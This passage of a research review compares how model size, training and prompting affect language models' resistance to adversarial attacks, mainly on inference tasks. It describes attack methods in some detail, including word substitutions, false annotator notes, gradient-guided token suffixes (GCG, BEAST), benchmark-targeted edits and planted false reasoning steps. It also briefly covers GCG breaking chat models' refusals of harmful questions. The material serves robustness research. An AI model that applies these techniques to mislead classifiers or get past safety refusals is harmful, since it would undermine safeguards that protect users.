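| Hasty generalisation | Concludes too much from too little | 66.5% | 78.7% | 85.2% |
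| False cause | Claims a causal link that isn't there | 67.7% | 78.2% | 86.0% |
| Slippery slope | Claims that one step must lead to an extreme | 75.4% | 87.0% | 88.1% |
| Red herring | Changes the subject | 68.8% | 82.5% | 89.1% |
| Ad hominem | Attacks the person who disagrees | 76.8% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Circular reasoning | Assumes what it sets out to prove | 77.3% | 83.5% | 93.0% |

Equivocation worked at every model size, and the 70B model resisted it less well than the 8B model. Straw man arguments still succeeded more than 40% of the time against the largest model. Shen and colleagues conclude that models are weakest against distraction and distortion in general, but two of the fallacies they put in that group, red herring and ad hominem, were among the least effective of the ten.

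The effect of appeals to authority depends on the model. Larger Llama models resisted them better. GPT-4 was much better than the largest Llama at resisting equivocation, but on one question set it resisted only 39.2% of appeals to authority, its lowest score on that set by more than 20 points.

### What might separate the cases

No study has taken one set of models and varied the features of the added text one at a time, so any account of why the results split is an interpretation. Three features seem likely to matter:

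| Attack | Can the model check the added text? | Does it claim authority? | Is following it a reasonable reading of the task? | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped labels | Yes, against the usual meaning of the labels | Indirectly, as the user's own examples | Yes | Follow it more |
| Distracting words | It makes no claim to check | No | No | Resist a weak attack better |
| Reviewer's note | Often not | Yes | Often | Follow it more, in one small comparison |
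| Fallacious argument | Yes, against known facts | In one of the ten types | No | Resist it better |

The ability to check the text can't be the whole explanation. A large model gets the same kind of pair right when the examples are correct, so it can evidently tell that swapped labels are unusual, but it follows them anyway. Checking probably matters more for the reviewer's notes. One post labelled hateful reads "hope everything goes well at berkeley today", and a model can hardly refute the false note on such a post from the post alone. By contrast, knowledge of chemistry is enough to reject the argument for silicon, much as it was enough to reject many of the false hints.

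Authority alone doesn't explain this either, because larger Llama models resisted appeals to it better. The moderation study also can't isolate its effect, because every note cites a trained annotator.

The factor that best fits the four cases is whether following the text is a reasonable reading of the task. Examples define a task, and a moderator's rules define what counts as hateful. A more capable model is more likely to notice a new definition and apply it. The LoFa results offer some further support, because size helped least against equivocation, the fallacy that changes what a word in the question means. But the four studies used different models, so differences in training could also produce this pattern.

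If the interpretation is right, larger models should resist some false notes in NLI better than smaller models do, and others worse. Suppose a note on the guitar pair gives the label as neutral because a guitar isn't an instrument. General knowledge about guitars is enough to reject that note, and a larger model should do so more reliably. A different note might state that annotators on this project choose entailment only when the hypothesis is logically guaranteed. Under that rule, "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived" no longer entails that some died, so a larger model should be more likely to switch to neutral. A benchmark that kept the original label would score that switch as an error.

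## Results by model size on inference tasks

Most studies of false hints, notes and arguments used tasks other than NLI, so their findings on model size may not apply to NLI. Only a few studies have compared several models on altered NLI pairs or instructions, and most of the models they used date from 2022 to 2024. In these studies, results depend more on how a model was trained and prompted than on its size.

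### When each model attacks itself

Xu and colleagues used PromptAttack on two sizes of Meta's Llama 2, from July 2023, and on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, whose size OpenAI has not published. The model rewrites one text of each pair in nine ways, and the attack succeeds if any rewrite changes a correct answer. These are the success rates:

| Model | MNLI, same genres as training | MNLI, other genres | RTE | QNLI |
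|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 63.1% | 70.8% | 34.8% | 45.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 69.9% | 72.1% | 39.6% | 78.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44.0% | 43.5% | 34.3% | 40.4% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 is more robust than Llama 2 and that the 13B model seems more vulnerable than the 7B one, but these figures alone are not enough to establish either conclusion.

Each model is supposed to write its own attacks, so changing the victim also changes the attacker. A model that writes poor rewrites will look robust, because the fidelity filter rejects them and the attacks count as failures. Something like this happened when Xu and colleagues added five examples of the requested change to the guidance. Llama 2 7B copied the layout of the examples, including the arrow between the old and new sentences. For the guitar premise, it might return "A man is playing a guitar on a crowded street. -> A man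 is playing a guitarr on a crowded street." On RTE, Llama 2 7B looked more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 before filtering, with attack success rates of 53.9% and 43.4% respectively, but less vulnerable after filtering, when the rates fell to 25.4% and 36.1%.

In the October 2023 version of the paper, the 13B figures are identical on every task to those in a separate table, which shows how well the 7B model's rewrites work on the 13B model. Either the 13B model did not generate the attacks behind its figures, or one table repeats the other's numbers by mistake.

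Even if the figures are right, the gap between the two sizes is small compared with the effect of how the instruction is worded. Xu and colleagues averaged results over several versions of the task instruction. For the 13B model, the standard deviation across these versions was 15 points on MNLI (same genres) and 19 on RTE, while the two sizes differed by 7 and 5 points.

### The same rewrites for every model

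A fairer comparison comes from an experiment in which Xu and colleagues tried GPT-3.5's rewrites on other models. Every model then faces the same attacker, though the attack can still pick whichever of the nine rewrites fools the model in question. They also tested two small classifiers, fine-tuned on each dataset:

| Model | Parameters | MNLI, same genres | MNLI, other genres | RTE | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
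| BERT-base (2018) | 0.1 billion | 24.2% | 22.4% | 33.3% | 30.1% |
| RoBERTa-base (2019) | 0.1 billion | 22.4% | 19.6% | 33.3% | 26.9% |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 7 billion | 79.8% | 81.4% | 44.1% | 54.5% |
| Llama 2 13B (2023) | 13 billion | 80.5% | 81.5% | 45.3% | 85.4% |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | Not published | 46.0% | 44.1% | 36.1% | 49.0% |

GPT-3.5 should be at a disadvantage because it is the only model tested on rewrites made to fool it. On MNLI, the rewrites still fooled it much less often than they fooled either Llama model, which makes its lead there more believable. The larger Llama model, with 6 billion more parameters, performed about the same as the smaller one on MNLI and RTE, and far worse on QNLI.

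The smallest models did best on every dataset. Xu and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning, because BERT and RoBERTa were trained on each dataset while the language models had only a prompt. That is probably part of the reason, but the attacks in this test weren't designed to find BERT's own weaknesses. TextFooler's were, and they reduced BERT's accuracy on MNLI to below 10%. The results show that rewrites made for GPT-3.5 often don't work on BERT, but not that BERT is robust.

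### Demonstrations change the ranking

All of these success rates are averages over prompts with and without demonstrations. Xu and colleagues also report results for each kind of prompt for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, with each model attacking itself. Averaging their figures within each kind gives:

| Dataset | Llama 2 7B, no demonstrations | GPT-3.5, no demonstrations | Llama 2 7B, with demonstrations | GPT-3.5, with demonstrations |
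|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, same genres | 50.1% | 49.0% | 76.2% | 39.0% |
| MNLI, other genres | 52.9% | 48.0% | 88.7% | 39.0% |
| RTE | 24.8% | 34.9% | 44.8% | 33.7% |
| QNLI | 6.0% | 37.9% | 85.2% | 42.9% |

Without demonstrations, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B were about equally easy to fool on MNLI, and Llama 2 7B looked more robust on RTE and QNLI. GPT-3.5's overall lead in robustness comes almost entirely from the prompts with demonstrations. A larger model may therefore resist attacks better partly because it uses its prompt well, even if it processes the altered sentence no more reliably.

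The 6% on QNLI is suspiciously low and could come from a model that gives nearly every pair the same label. This is hard to check because Xu and colleagues don't report how many pairs each model got right before the attack. Zhu and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 2 13B got only 14.9% of QNLI pairs right with unaltered instructions, while guessing would get about half. If the 13B model did as badly in Xu and colleagues' test, the attack's 78.4% success rate against it would be calculated from only about 15 of every 100 pairs. QNLI is therefore a poor basis for comparing the two Llama models.

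### Scores on AdvGLUE

AdvGLUE gives every model the same ready-made examples, built against BERT and RoBERTa, so none of the language models is the intended target. Xu and colleagues report these success rates:

| Model | MNLI, same genres | MNLI, other genres | RTE | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62.3% | 61.4% | 13.9% | 31.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.3% | 57.9% | 16.1% | 50.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.3% | 34.8% | 23.1% | 22.0% |

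On MNLI, attack success rates fall from the 7B model to the 13B model to GPT-3.5, as expected if size helps, but on RTE they rise in that order. The 13B model's small advantage over the 7B model on MNLI disappears when the adversarial examples come from GPT-3.5, so it may reflect which weaknesses Llama 2 shares with BERT.

For GPT-4, from March 2023, Zhu and colleagues report accuracy instead:

| Dataset | Ordinary pairs | AdvGLUE pairs | Relative drop |
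|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 81.1% | 63.6% | 21% |
| RTE | 87.5% | 74.1% | 15% |
| QNLI | 64.5% | 62.8% | 3% |

The drops are smaller than GPT-3.5's success rates, but the two measures aren't equivalent. The samples are also small. GPT-4's AdvGLUE percentages are consistent with test sets of 81 pairs for RTE and 121 for MNLI, which would give margins of error of about 10 and 9 points. The scores on ordinary pairs aren't consistent with those set sizes, so they probably come from different pairs. Part of each drop could therefore reflect harder sentences.

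### Altered instructions

In PromptRobust, Zhu and colleagues left the pairs alone and altered the instruction. They searched for damaging instructions separately for each model except GPT-4, which got the ones made for ChatGPT. The first figure in each cell is accuracy with clean instructions and the second is the average relative drop under attack:

| Model | Parameters | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | WNLI |
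|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large (2022) | 0.8 billion | 81% / 8% | 85% / 33% | 84% / 8% | 62% / 13% |
| Vicuna (2023) | 13 billion | 13% / 67% | 28% / 87% | 30% / 78% | 23% / 78% |
| Llama 2 chat (2023) | 13 billion | 57% / 32% | 15% / 51% | 48% / 68% | 41% / 73% |
| Flan-UL2 (2023) | 20 billion | 84% / 6% | 94% / 5% | 93% / 2% | 78% / 4% |
| ChatGPT (2022) | Not published | 77% / 13% | 78% / 25% | 81% / 9% | 61% / 14% |
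| GPT-4 (2023) | Not published | 81% / −3% | 65% / 5% | 88% / 3% | Not given / 4% |

Flan-T5-large is by far the smallest model whose size is known, yet it lost much less than the two 13B models on every dataset. Its average drop over the four datasets is about the same as ChatGPT's (15.5% and 15.3%). On MNLI, it started ahead of ChatGPT and lost less, so it would have kept roughly 75% accuracy under attack, compared with 67% for ChatGPT.

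The two Flan models make the best size comparison in the table. Both use the T5 architecture, and Google tuned both on the Flan collection, a large set of tasks written as instructions. Flan-UL2 has 25 times as many parameters as the other model, and its performance dropped less on all four datasets. Most of its advantage comes from QNLI, where it dropped 5%, compared with 33% for the smaller model. This is some evidence that size helps when the later training is similar, although the two models also learned from plain text in different ways before the tuning.

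GPT-4's small drops can't be compared directly with the other models' drops, and GPT-4 is more vulnerable to altered words than those drops suggest. Across all of the benchmark's tasks, GPT-4 lost 27% of its performance on instructions that BERT-ATTACK had altered to fool ChatGPT, while Flan-T5-large lost 21% on BERT-ATTACK instructions made specifically for it.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the 7B, 13B and 70B chat versions of Llama 2. This is a better test of size because the three models share their tuning data and methods, but it used film reviews and grammar judgements rather than NLI. The 70B model was usually the most accurate with clean instructions. Under attack, a smaller model sometimes did better, and Zhu and colleagues do not settle on a reason.

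### Same size, different training

Accuracy can differ more between models of the same size than between models of very different sizes. GPT-NeoX-20B, a 2022 model without instruction tuning, has as many parameters as Flan-UL2. With clean instructions, it got 0% of MNLI pairs, 4% of QNLI pairs and 3% of RTE pairs right, while Flan-UL2 got 84%, 94% and 93%. Scores so far below chance suggest that GPT-NeoX-20B rarely gave a valid label. Zhu and colleagues left it out of the attacks, along with two other models that did about as badly.

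Vicuna and Llama 2 chat are related models with 13 billion parameters each, but Vicuna lost about twice as much of its accuracy on MNLI. Vicuna is an earlier LLaMA model tuned on about 70,000 user-shared conversations. Llama 2 chat differs in both pretraining and tuning, so the gap can't be attributed to either one. In a more closely matched comparison, again on film reviews, the chat version of Llama 2 7B resisted attacks better than the base version.

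Zhu and colleagues offer two explanations for why training matters. Tuning on large labelled datasets may make a model less dependent on the exact wording of an instruction, or the model may have memorised some of the answers. Both could apply to the Flan models, because the Flan collection includes NLI datasets. A model trained on thousands of MNLI pairs can probably identify the task from the premise and hypothesis alone, even if the instruction is garbled. That would protect it from altered instructions but not necessarily from altered pairs.

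### ANLI by model size

The clearest gains from size appear on ANLI, a set of pairs that crowdworkers wrote to fool BERT and RoBERTa. Madaan and colleagues tested six models on the 1,200 development pairs from its third round: Llama 3.1 (July 2024) at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and three Mistral models released in 2023 and 2024. Larger models scored higher within both families. The best were far ahead of a fine-tuned BERT, but none got more than 70% right. The RoBERTa classifier that Nie and colleagues trained on all of their data when they built the dataset scored 44.4% on that round's test set.

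The larger models' higher scores on ANLI could mean that they are harder to mislead or just that they are better at inference, since they were also more accurate on ordinary pairs from SNLI and MNLI. The ANLI scores alone can't separate these explanations, because the workers wrote each hypothesis from scratch and there is no unaltered version of the pair to compare it with. ANLI would be evidence of extra resistance only if the gap between sizes were wider there than on ordinary pairs of similar difficulty.

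It is also unclear how much of the remaining 30% is error. The MNLI mistakes by Llama 3.1 405B that Madaan and colleagues examined were all open to interpretation, but ChaosNLI has no ANLI pairs, so it can't be used to check whether the same is true of ANLI.

The amount of training also matters. The 70B model that Madaan and colleagues trained from scratch began to improve on ANLI after about 250 billion tokens and passed the fine-tuned BERT after 500 billion. Their 8B model was still at chance on MNLI and SNLI after 2 trillion. The released Llama 3.1 8B does much better on those datasets, so Madaan and colleagues infer that a model of this size learns the task late in training. An 8B model that does poorly on NLI may therefore just need more text. The three released Llama models all trained on the same amount of text, so the 405B model also received about 50 times as much computation as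 the 8B one.

On ChaosNLI, larger models' probabilities for the three labels also came closer to the shares of human votes, whereas an earlier study of BERT-era models had found no such effect of size. All six models were still much further from the human votes than one group of people is from another. A closer match could matter for attacks, because if a model is unsure mainly where people disagree, its margins will be small on disputed pairs and large on clear ones. The easiest answers to change would then be those on disputed pairs, where a change matters least.

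### Newer models

No study appears to have attacked several sizes of a current frontier model on NLI pairs with a separate search against each size. Attacks on newer models mostly use other tasks, such as Lu and colleagues' hate-speech test of three Qwen3.5 models. Recent NLI attacks are often tested only on older models. For example, Chen and colleagues trained an attacker by reinforcement learning in 2026 and tested it on SNLI and MNLI against BERT classifiers.

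NLI is no longer one of the standard tests for new models. Madaan and colleagues found in 2024 that only one release paper for a large language model, GPT-3's from 2020, reported an NLI score, and that score covered just one part of ANLI. *The ROI of Small Examples* (2026), a study of how to choose demonstrations when prompt length is limited, still uses ANLI's third round for its NLI experiments. A ceiling of 70% for base models from 2024 is a poor guide to what models can do in 2026, especially since Madaan and colleagues tested no instruction-tuned versions.

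Nakamura and colleagues' modus tollens pairs fooled GPT-4 far less often than GPT-3 or ChatGPT, which is the only clear sign of progress between model generations under attack. OpenAI changed the training data and tuning between these models and hasn't published the size of the later ones, so this result doesn't show that size caused the improvement.

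## Size tested within model families, with stronger attackers and adversarial training

Researchers have isolated the effect of size better on other tasks than on NLI. In the best-controlled experiments, they trained several sizes of one model family in the same way and searched for attacks on each size separately. These models classified emails, film reviews and news stories.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran the largest of these experiments. They used Pythia, a family of open models that all learned from the same 300 billion tokens of text, at sizes from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters. They also used Qwen2.5, a stronger and more recent family, from 0.5 to 14 billion. They replaced each model's output layer with one that chooses between two labels, then fine-tuned the model on 20,000 examples of a single task. Pythia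 did all six tasks and Qwen2.5 did the first four:

| Task | What the model decides | Accuracy before the attack, smallest and largest Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% / 99.0% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1% / 95.5% |
| Helpful | Which of two conversations has the more helpful assistant | 60.9% / 60.9% |
| Harmless | Which of two conversations has the more harmless assistant | 59.4% / 68.8% |
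| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% / 99.5% |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% / 96.0% |

### How close the tasks are to NLI

In four of the six tasks, the model must compare two parts of the input, as in NLI. These comparisons are either much simpler than NLI (passwords and word lengths) or matters of taste (helpful and harmless answers). The results are easier to interpret than those of PromptRobust because the models' fixed output layer always gives a valid label.

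The attacks are further from NLI than the tasks are. All three add tokens to the end of the original text without changing it. A spam email is still spam with ten strange words after it, which is why *Does robustness improve with scale?*, an earlier post on the same project, used this kind of attack and left synonyms and rephrasing for later. The results therefore don't show how size affects a model's response to synonym substitutions, such as replacing "crowded" with "busy".

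Added tokens might also do more damage in NLI than in an email. SNLI hypotheses are so short that ten added tokens would usually outnumber the original ones. Some additions would change the correct label, as "nobody" arguably does, so people would have to check the attacked pairs.

### Random and guided attacks

The weakest of the three attacks, RandomToken, draws ten tokens at random and checks whether the model's answer changes. If it doesn't, the attack discards all ten and draws again, up to 1,280 times.

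Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) adds ten arbitrary tokens to a text and improves them step by step. Like the search for universal triggers, it uses the gradient to pick promising replacements, tests them and keeps the best. But GCG searches for separate tokens for each text, which makes it a much stronger attack.

BEAST needs no gradients from the victim model. It builds its addition one token at a time, up to 25 tokens. At each step, it extends each of the seven best partial versions in seven ways and keeps the best seven of the 49 results.

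### What size did without special training

Larger Pythia models were often more robust against GCG, but the benefit depended heavily on the task. On IMDB, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, it succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no visible difference to the attack's success, although the largest model was clearly more accurate than the smallest before the attack.

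These success rates are meaningful only for comparing model sizes. Howe and colleagues ran GCG for ten steps on IMDB, Spam and PasswordMatch but for two on the other tasks, to avoid success rates near 0% or 100%. A higher rate on one task than on another may therefore reflect the extra steps.

For Qwen2.5, larger size seemed to help on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam, and the trend on Helpful was unclear. Robustness also differed less between sizes than it did for Pythia, partly because the Qwen2.5 models span a narrower range of sizes. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's huge training set, much of it written by larger models, also plays a role.

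A seventh test used GCG to try to make the chat versions of Qwen2.5 answer harmful questions that they had refused. Each larger model was more robust than the next smaller one. These were the only models in the study with safety training, and Howe and colleagues think larger models benefit more from such training. The classifiers had no safety training, and their mixed results are hard to reconcile with the claim in *Bigger Is Safer* that capacity itself protects a model.

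### What more attack effort buys

An attacker's success is far more predictable than the effect of size. If $\rho$ is the success rate and $\kappa$ the computation spent on the attack, the results roughly follow

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\,\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and $a$ measures how quickly those odds rise as the attacker uses more computation. Suppose $a$ is 0.5 and an attack succeeds 1% of the time. With 100 times the computation, the odds rise tenfold and the success rate reaches about 9%. Another factor of 100 raises it to about 50%.

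Reaching the same success rate took more attack steps on larger Pythia models, but about the same number on all the Qwen2.5 models. Each step takes more compute on a larger model, so the larger models in both families always took more compute to attack. To remove that advantage, Howe and colleagues divided the compute used for the attack by the compute used to train the model originally. By this measure, larger models were still usually harder to attack, and additional attack compute often raised the success rate more slowly against them. One exception was the BEAST attack on Pythia in the Spam task, where additional compute raised the success rate faster against the larger models.

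The effect of model size depends on the kind of attack in other tasks too. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) found that breaking a model's refusals half the time took 20 times as much effort for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as for the 0.5-billion-parameter version when they used GCG, but less than 3 times as much when they used ready-made prompt templates.

### Training on attacked examples

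In adversarial training, the defender attacks the model and then trains it on the successful attacks with their correct labels. Howe and colleagues did this in rounds. In each round, they attacked the current version of the model, added 200 attacked texts to a pool, and then trained the model on 1,000 texts, some from the pool and some unaltered. Each new set of attacks therefore targeted the weaknesses that remained after the previous round of training.

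On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, the rate fell below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on unaltered texts usually held steady or improved. This is a far larger gain than Jin and colleagues got by retraining BERT on TextFooler's examples. Repeating the attack each round probably helped, and models can learn to ignore nonsense at the end of a text more easily than a synonym.

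Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they still needed more computation in total. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters needs eight rounds and one with 10 billion needs four. The larger model trains on half as many examples, but each one takes about ten times as much computation, so its training takes about five times as much overall.

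The comparison by round is flawed, though, because the training attacks strengthened faster for the larger models. For every model, the attacks grew from 8 steps in the early rounds to 64 in the last, but the smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for 5. After five rounds, the largest model had trained on 64-step attacks, while the smallest had trained on attacks of about 13 steps. This difference could explain some of the larger models' advantage.

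Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the public data from these experiments to measure how the computation needed for defence grows with model size. For Pythia, the computation needed to bring the attack success rate under 10% grew roughly as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large would therefore need about four times as much computation for adversarial training (95% interval, 2.6 to 6 times). The computation for Pythia's original training grows tenfold over the same range, so the defence takes a smaller share of the total as models grow.

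The uneven training schedule affects this estimate too. Canale also proves that if the total cost is a sum of parts that grow at different rates, a curve fitted to small models underestimates how fast the cost will grow in larger ones, because the fastest-growing part dominates only at large sizes.

### Attacks the model did not train on

Defenders rarely know which attack they will face, so adversarial training is more useful if it also protects against other attacks. Training against GCG also protected models of all sizes against BEAST, a weaker attack. Training against random tokens gave much less protection against GCG. It lowered GCG's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, and large models gained little. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models learned a simple way to handle strange text at the end of an input, which large models could already do.

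They also tested the models with the added tokens in other positions. After training on attacks at the end of the text, large Pythia models kept most of their protection against tokens inserted 90% of the way through, while some small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model of any size had reliable protection when the tokens came at the beginning. The models had apparently learned something about where the attack appears as well as how to ignore it.

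If adversarial training fails when the same kind of nonsense is moved to the front of a text, it is unlikely to protect a model against a synonym in the middle of a hypothesis. This is the strongest reason to doubt that the gains would carry over to NLI. Anyone defending an NLI system would have to train it on word substitutions directly and have people check the labels.

### When both sides spend more

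For each Pythia model on Spam, Howe and colleagues then plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation spent on adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the slope was below 1 for every model size, meaning that doubling the computation spent on training less than doubled the computation needed for the attack.

Here is an invented example with a slope of 0.5:

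| | Spent on adversarial training | Attack cost for 2% success |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 100 | 10 |
| Small model, four times the training | 400 | 20 |
| Larger model | 400 | 50 |

When the defender of the small model quadruples the training budget, the attack budget needed for a 2% success rate only doubles, from 10 to 20. An attacker who also quadruples their budget, from 10 to 40, then has twice what is needed and will succeed more than 2% of the time. The required attack budget grew even more slowly with the training budget when the attack differed from the one used in training.

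The last row shows how the balance could reverse. If the defender uses the 400 units on a larger model and the attack now takes 50, an attacker with 40 doesn't have enough. In the experiments, the lines for larger models did lie higher and further to the left. Howe and colleagues argue that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more resources than defending it.

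Part of that shift may be automatic when training and attacks are measured in raw computation. A model ten times as large might gain exactly as much from each round of training as the small one and fall to the same number of attack steps. Each training or attack step would take ten times as much computation, so after 1,000 units of training, an attack on the larger model would take 100 units. After the same 1,000 units of training, an attack on the small model would take only about 32. The larger model's line would therefore be higher, even though it gained no more from each round of training.

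In this example, though, the attack uses a tenth as much compute as the defence at both sizes, so the compute needed for each step can't reverse the balance by itself. Larger models would also have to gain more from each round. The evidence on this is mixed. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given success rate, but Howe and colleagues also found that large models that started ahead kept their lead without widening it.

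### Word substitutions on T5, OPT and Llama

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, used an attack closer to those on NLI. It uses the gradient to find an influential word, replaces it with a similar word that should raise the loss, and repeats. They fine-tuned several sizes of T5, OPT and Llama on five tasks, none of them NLI. The closest is MRPC, in which a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, or in effect whether each entails the other.

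The table gives the attack success rate for the smallest and largest model of each family:

| Dataset | T5, 60 million and 11 billion | OPT, 125 million and 13 billion | Llama, 7 and 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (same meaning) | 95.9% / 92.0% | 21.8% / 11.6% | 11.0% / 11.9% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 84.9% / 66.0% or 47.5% | 23.0% / 15.0% | 13.5% / 13.0% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 73.0% / 76.7% | 15.9% / 18.5% | 15.3% / 15.7% |
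| AGNews (news topics) | 58.1% / 8.1% | 25.9% / 18.1% | 21.6% / 17.7% |
| DBpedia (encyclopaedia topics) | 59.5% / 11.1% | 27.9% / 20.2% | 23.3% / 26.6% |

The paper gives two results for the largest T5 on IMDB. The worse one is probably a copying error, because it is identical to the result for Flan-T5. For T5 on AGNews, the paper reports an attack success rate of 15.3%, but the accuracies it reports before and after the attack give 8.1%.

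Size helped T5 a lot on the two topic datasets but very little on MRPC. The attack success rate on MRPC didn't follow a simple trend, as it was 77.7% at 770 million parameters and rose again at larger sizes. Yang and colleagues suggest that a larger model's gradients may help the attacker find the right words more precisely. OPT's success rate on MRPC fell with size, apart from a small rise between the two smallest models. This is the best sign in the study that size might help when a model compares two sentences.

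Robustness varied much more with model family than with size. On MRPC, the attack fooled the largest T5 on 92% of the pairs it had originally classified correctly, and the smallest OPT on 22%. Yang and colleagues credit OPT's architecture, which generates text one token at a time without a separate encoder for the input. However, the attack changed about 7–12% of the words in T5's sentences and only 3–6% in OPT's, so the two families may not have faced equally strong attacks.

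Some of the edits also make the correct answer doubtful. In one MRPC example, the attack replaced "highway" with "avenue" and "motorists" with "chauffeurs" in one of the two sentences. A person could reasonably say the sentences no longer mean the same thing.

Two results affect how far these studies apply to prompted language models. Adding a separate output layer for the labels, as Howe and colleagues did, raised the attack success rate on IMDB from 23.0% to 31.5% for the smallest OPT but only from 15.0% to 16.4% for the largest. The benefit of size could therefore look greater in classifiers than in models that answer in words. Flan-T5, which held up well against garbled instructions in PromptRobust, was easier to fool than plain T5 at four of five sizes when the attack changed the input text.

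### Attacks aimed at the larger model

A larger model can also score worse because the attacker chose it as the target. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) looked for edits that lower one model's score while leaving other models' scores unchanged. They used 285 questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU and changed the question or the instruction but not the answer options. The most effective attack they chose, BAE, replaces words with ones generated by BERT.

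They report that the largest model in a family sometimes lost much more accuracy than its smaller siblings, and take this as a sign that adding parameters doesn't guarantee robustness. But within each family, they always aimed the attack at the largest model in the comparison. The results for Llama 3.2 show how much this matters:

| Target of the attack | 1 billion | 3 billion | 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
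| No attack | 45% | 59% | 69% |
| The 3-billion model | 40% | 42% | Not tested |
| The 11-billion model | 42% | 51% | 52% |

When the 11-billion model was the target, it lost 17 points and the 3-billion model lost 8. When the 3-billion model was the target, that model also lost 17 points, a slightly larger share of its starting accuracy (29%, compared with 25% for the 11-billion model). Comparing the models' losses when each was the target therefore gives no sign that the larger one is more fragile.

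Dubrovsky and colleagues also ran a version of the search that accepts an edit only if it makes the target model answer wrongly and leaves the other models' answers correct. The 11-billion-parameter model then fell to 59%, and the 3-billion model rose to 60%. In the Qwen2 family, the 7-billion model fell from 74% to 58%, while the 1.5-billion model rose from 58% to 62%. The search was built to find such reversals, so they are weak evidence about robustness, but they show that someone who picks the altered questions can decide which model looks better. Someone could do the same with a fixed set of altered NLI pairs.

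### Protecting a smaller model

Switching to a larger model is expensive, so a defender might prefer to protect a smaller one. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines three defences around Llama 3 8B. The first refuses an input if the model's probabilities for its first output token are spread too widely. The second trains the model to label its answer as sure or unsure, and refuses if the label is unsure. The third removes the strongest shared direction from the model's internal representation of the text, on the theory that attackers exploit it. A small network then selects which of the three to rely on for each input.

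One of their test sets is FEVER, which consists of factual claims to verify and so comes closer to NLI than spam or film reviews do. They attacked it with typos and synonyms, using TextFooler, TextBugger and two similar methods. For comparison, they included FreeLB, a form of adversarial training that shifts the vectors representing the words and leaves the words themselves unchanged:

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Accuracy on unaltered claims | Accuracy under attack | Refused under attack |
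|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 51.8% | 24.5% | None |
| FreeLB | 76.3% | 67.3% | None |
| Third defence alone | 81.7% | 76.3% | None |
| All three combined | 95.1% | 89.4% | 81.1% |

The combined defence looks best only because the accuracy figures exclude refusals. Under attack, it answered about 19% of the claims and got 89.4% of those right, which is about 17% of all claims, compared with 24.5% for the undefended model. On unaltered claims, it refused 14% and got about 82% of the total right, the same as the third defence alone.

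Refusing can still be useful if people review the refused claims, because a system that recognises most attacks and passes them on is safer than one that answers wrongly. But an attacker who only wants to stop a true claim from being confirmed may be satisfied with a refusal. The third defence is more impressive for a system that has to answer, since it lost only about 5 points under attack.

FreeLB's result on FEVER did not extend to every task. On a set of common-sense questions, the model trained with FreeLB dropped from 74.1% to 22.1% under attack, while the undefended model dropped from 68.1% to 48.0%. Abouzaid and colleagues attribute such failures to the mismatch between small shifts in word vectors and actual word changes.

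They tested only one model size, so it's unclear how a larger model without the defence would compare. They also left for future work the attack that matters most for a defence like this, in which the attacker knows about all three components and searches for edits that get past the network choosing between them.

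## Whether reasoning before answering helps

A model can get better at inference by having more parameters or by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. These steps can help the model detect that an edit hasn't changed the correct answer. They also give an attacker something new to corrupt, because the model reads its earlier steps when it writes the later ones.

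Here are two invented chains of reasoning for the guitar pair, whose hypothesis is "A man is playing an instrument". In one, the attacker has misspelt a word in the premise. In the other, the attacker has left the premise intact but added a note claiming that guitars don't count as instruments.

| Step | "Guitr" in the premise | False note added |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the premise | A man is playing a guitar (misspelt) on a crowded street. | A man is playing a guitar on a crowded street. |
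| Check "a man" | The premise mentions a man. | The premise mentions a man. |
| Check "playing an instrument" | A guitar is an instrument, so this holds. | According to the note, a guitar isn't an instrument, so this doesn't follow. |
| Label | Entailment | Neutral |

Restating the premise corrects the typo, so later steps can use the corrected version. With the false note, one of the reasoning steps is wrong, and the label follows logically from that step.

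### A false step in the chain

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partly finished solutions to school maths problems, with errors planted in the reasoning, and asked the models to finish them. In one problem, a boy has 42 + 14 buttons and gives half away, but the planted line puts the sum at 54. GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. On another problem, Gemini 3 Flash recalculated the false line, called it a typo and got the right answer.

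The table shows accuracy for some of the models, on 100 problems each:

| Model | Correct partial solution | One false equation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
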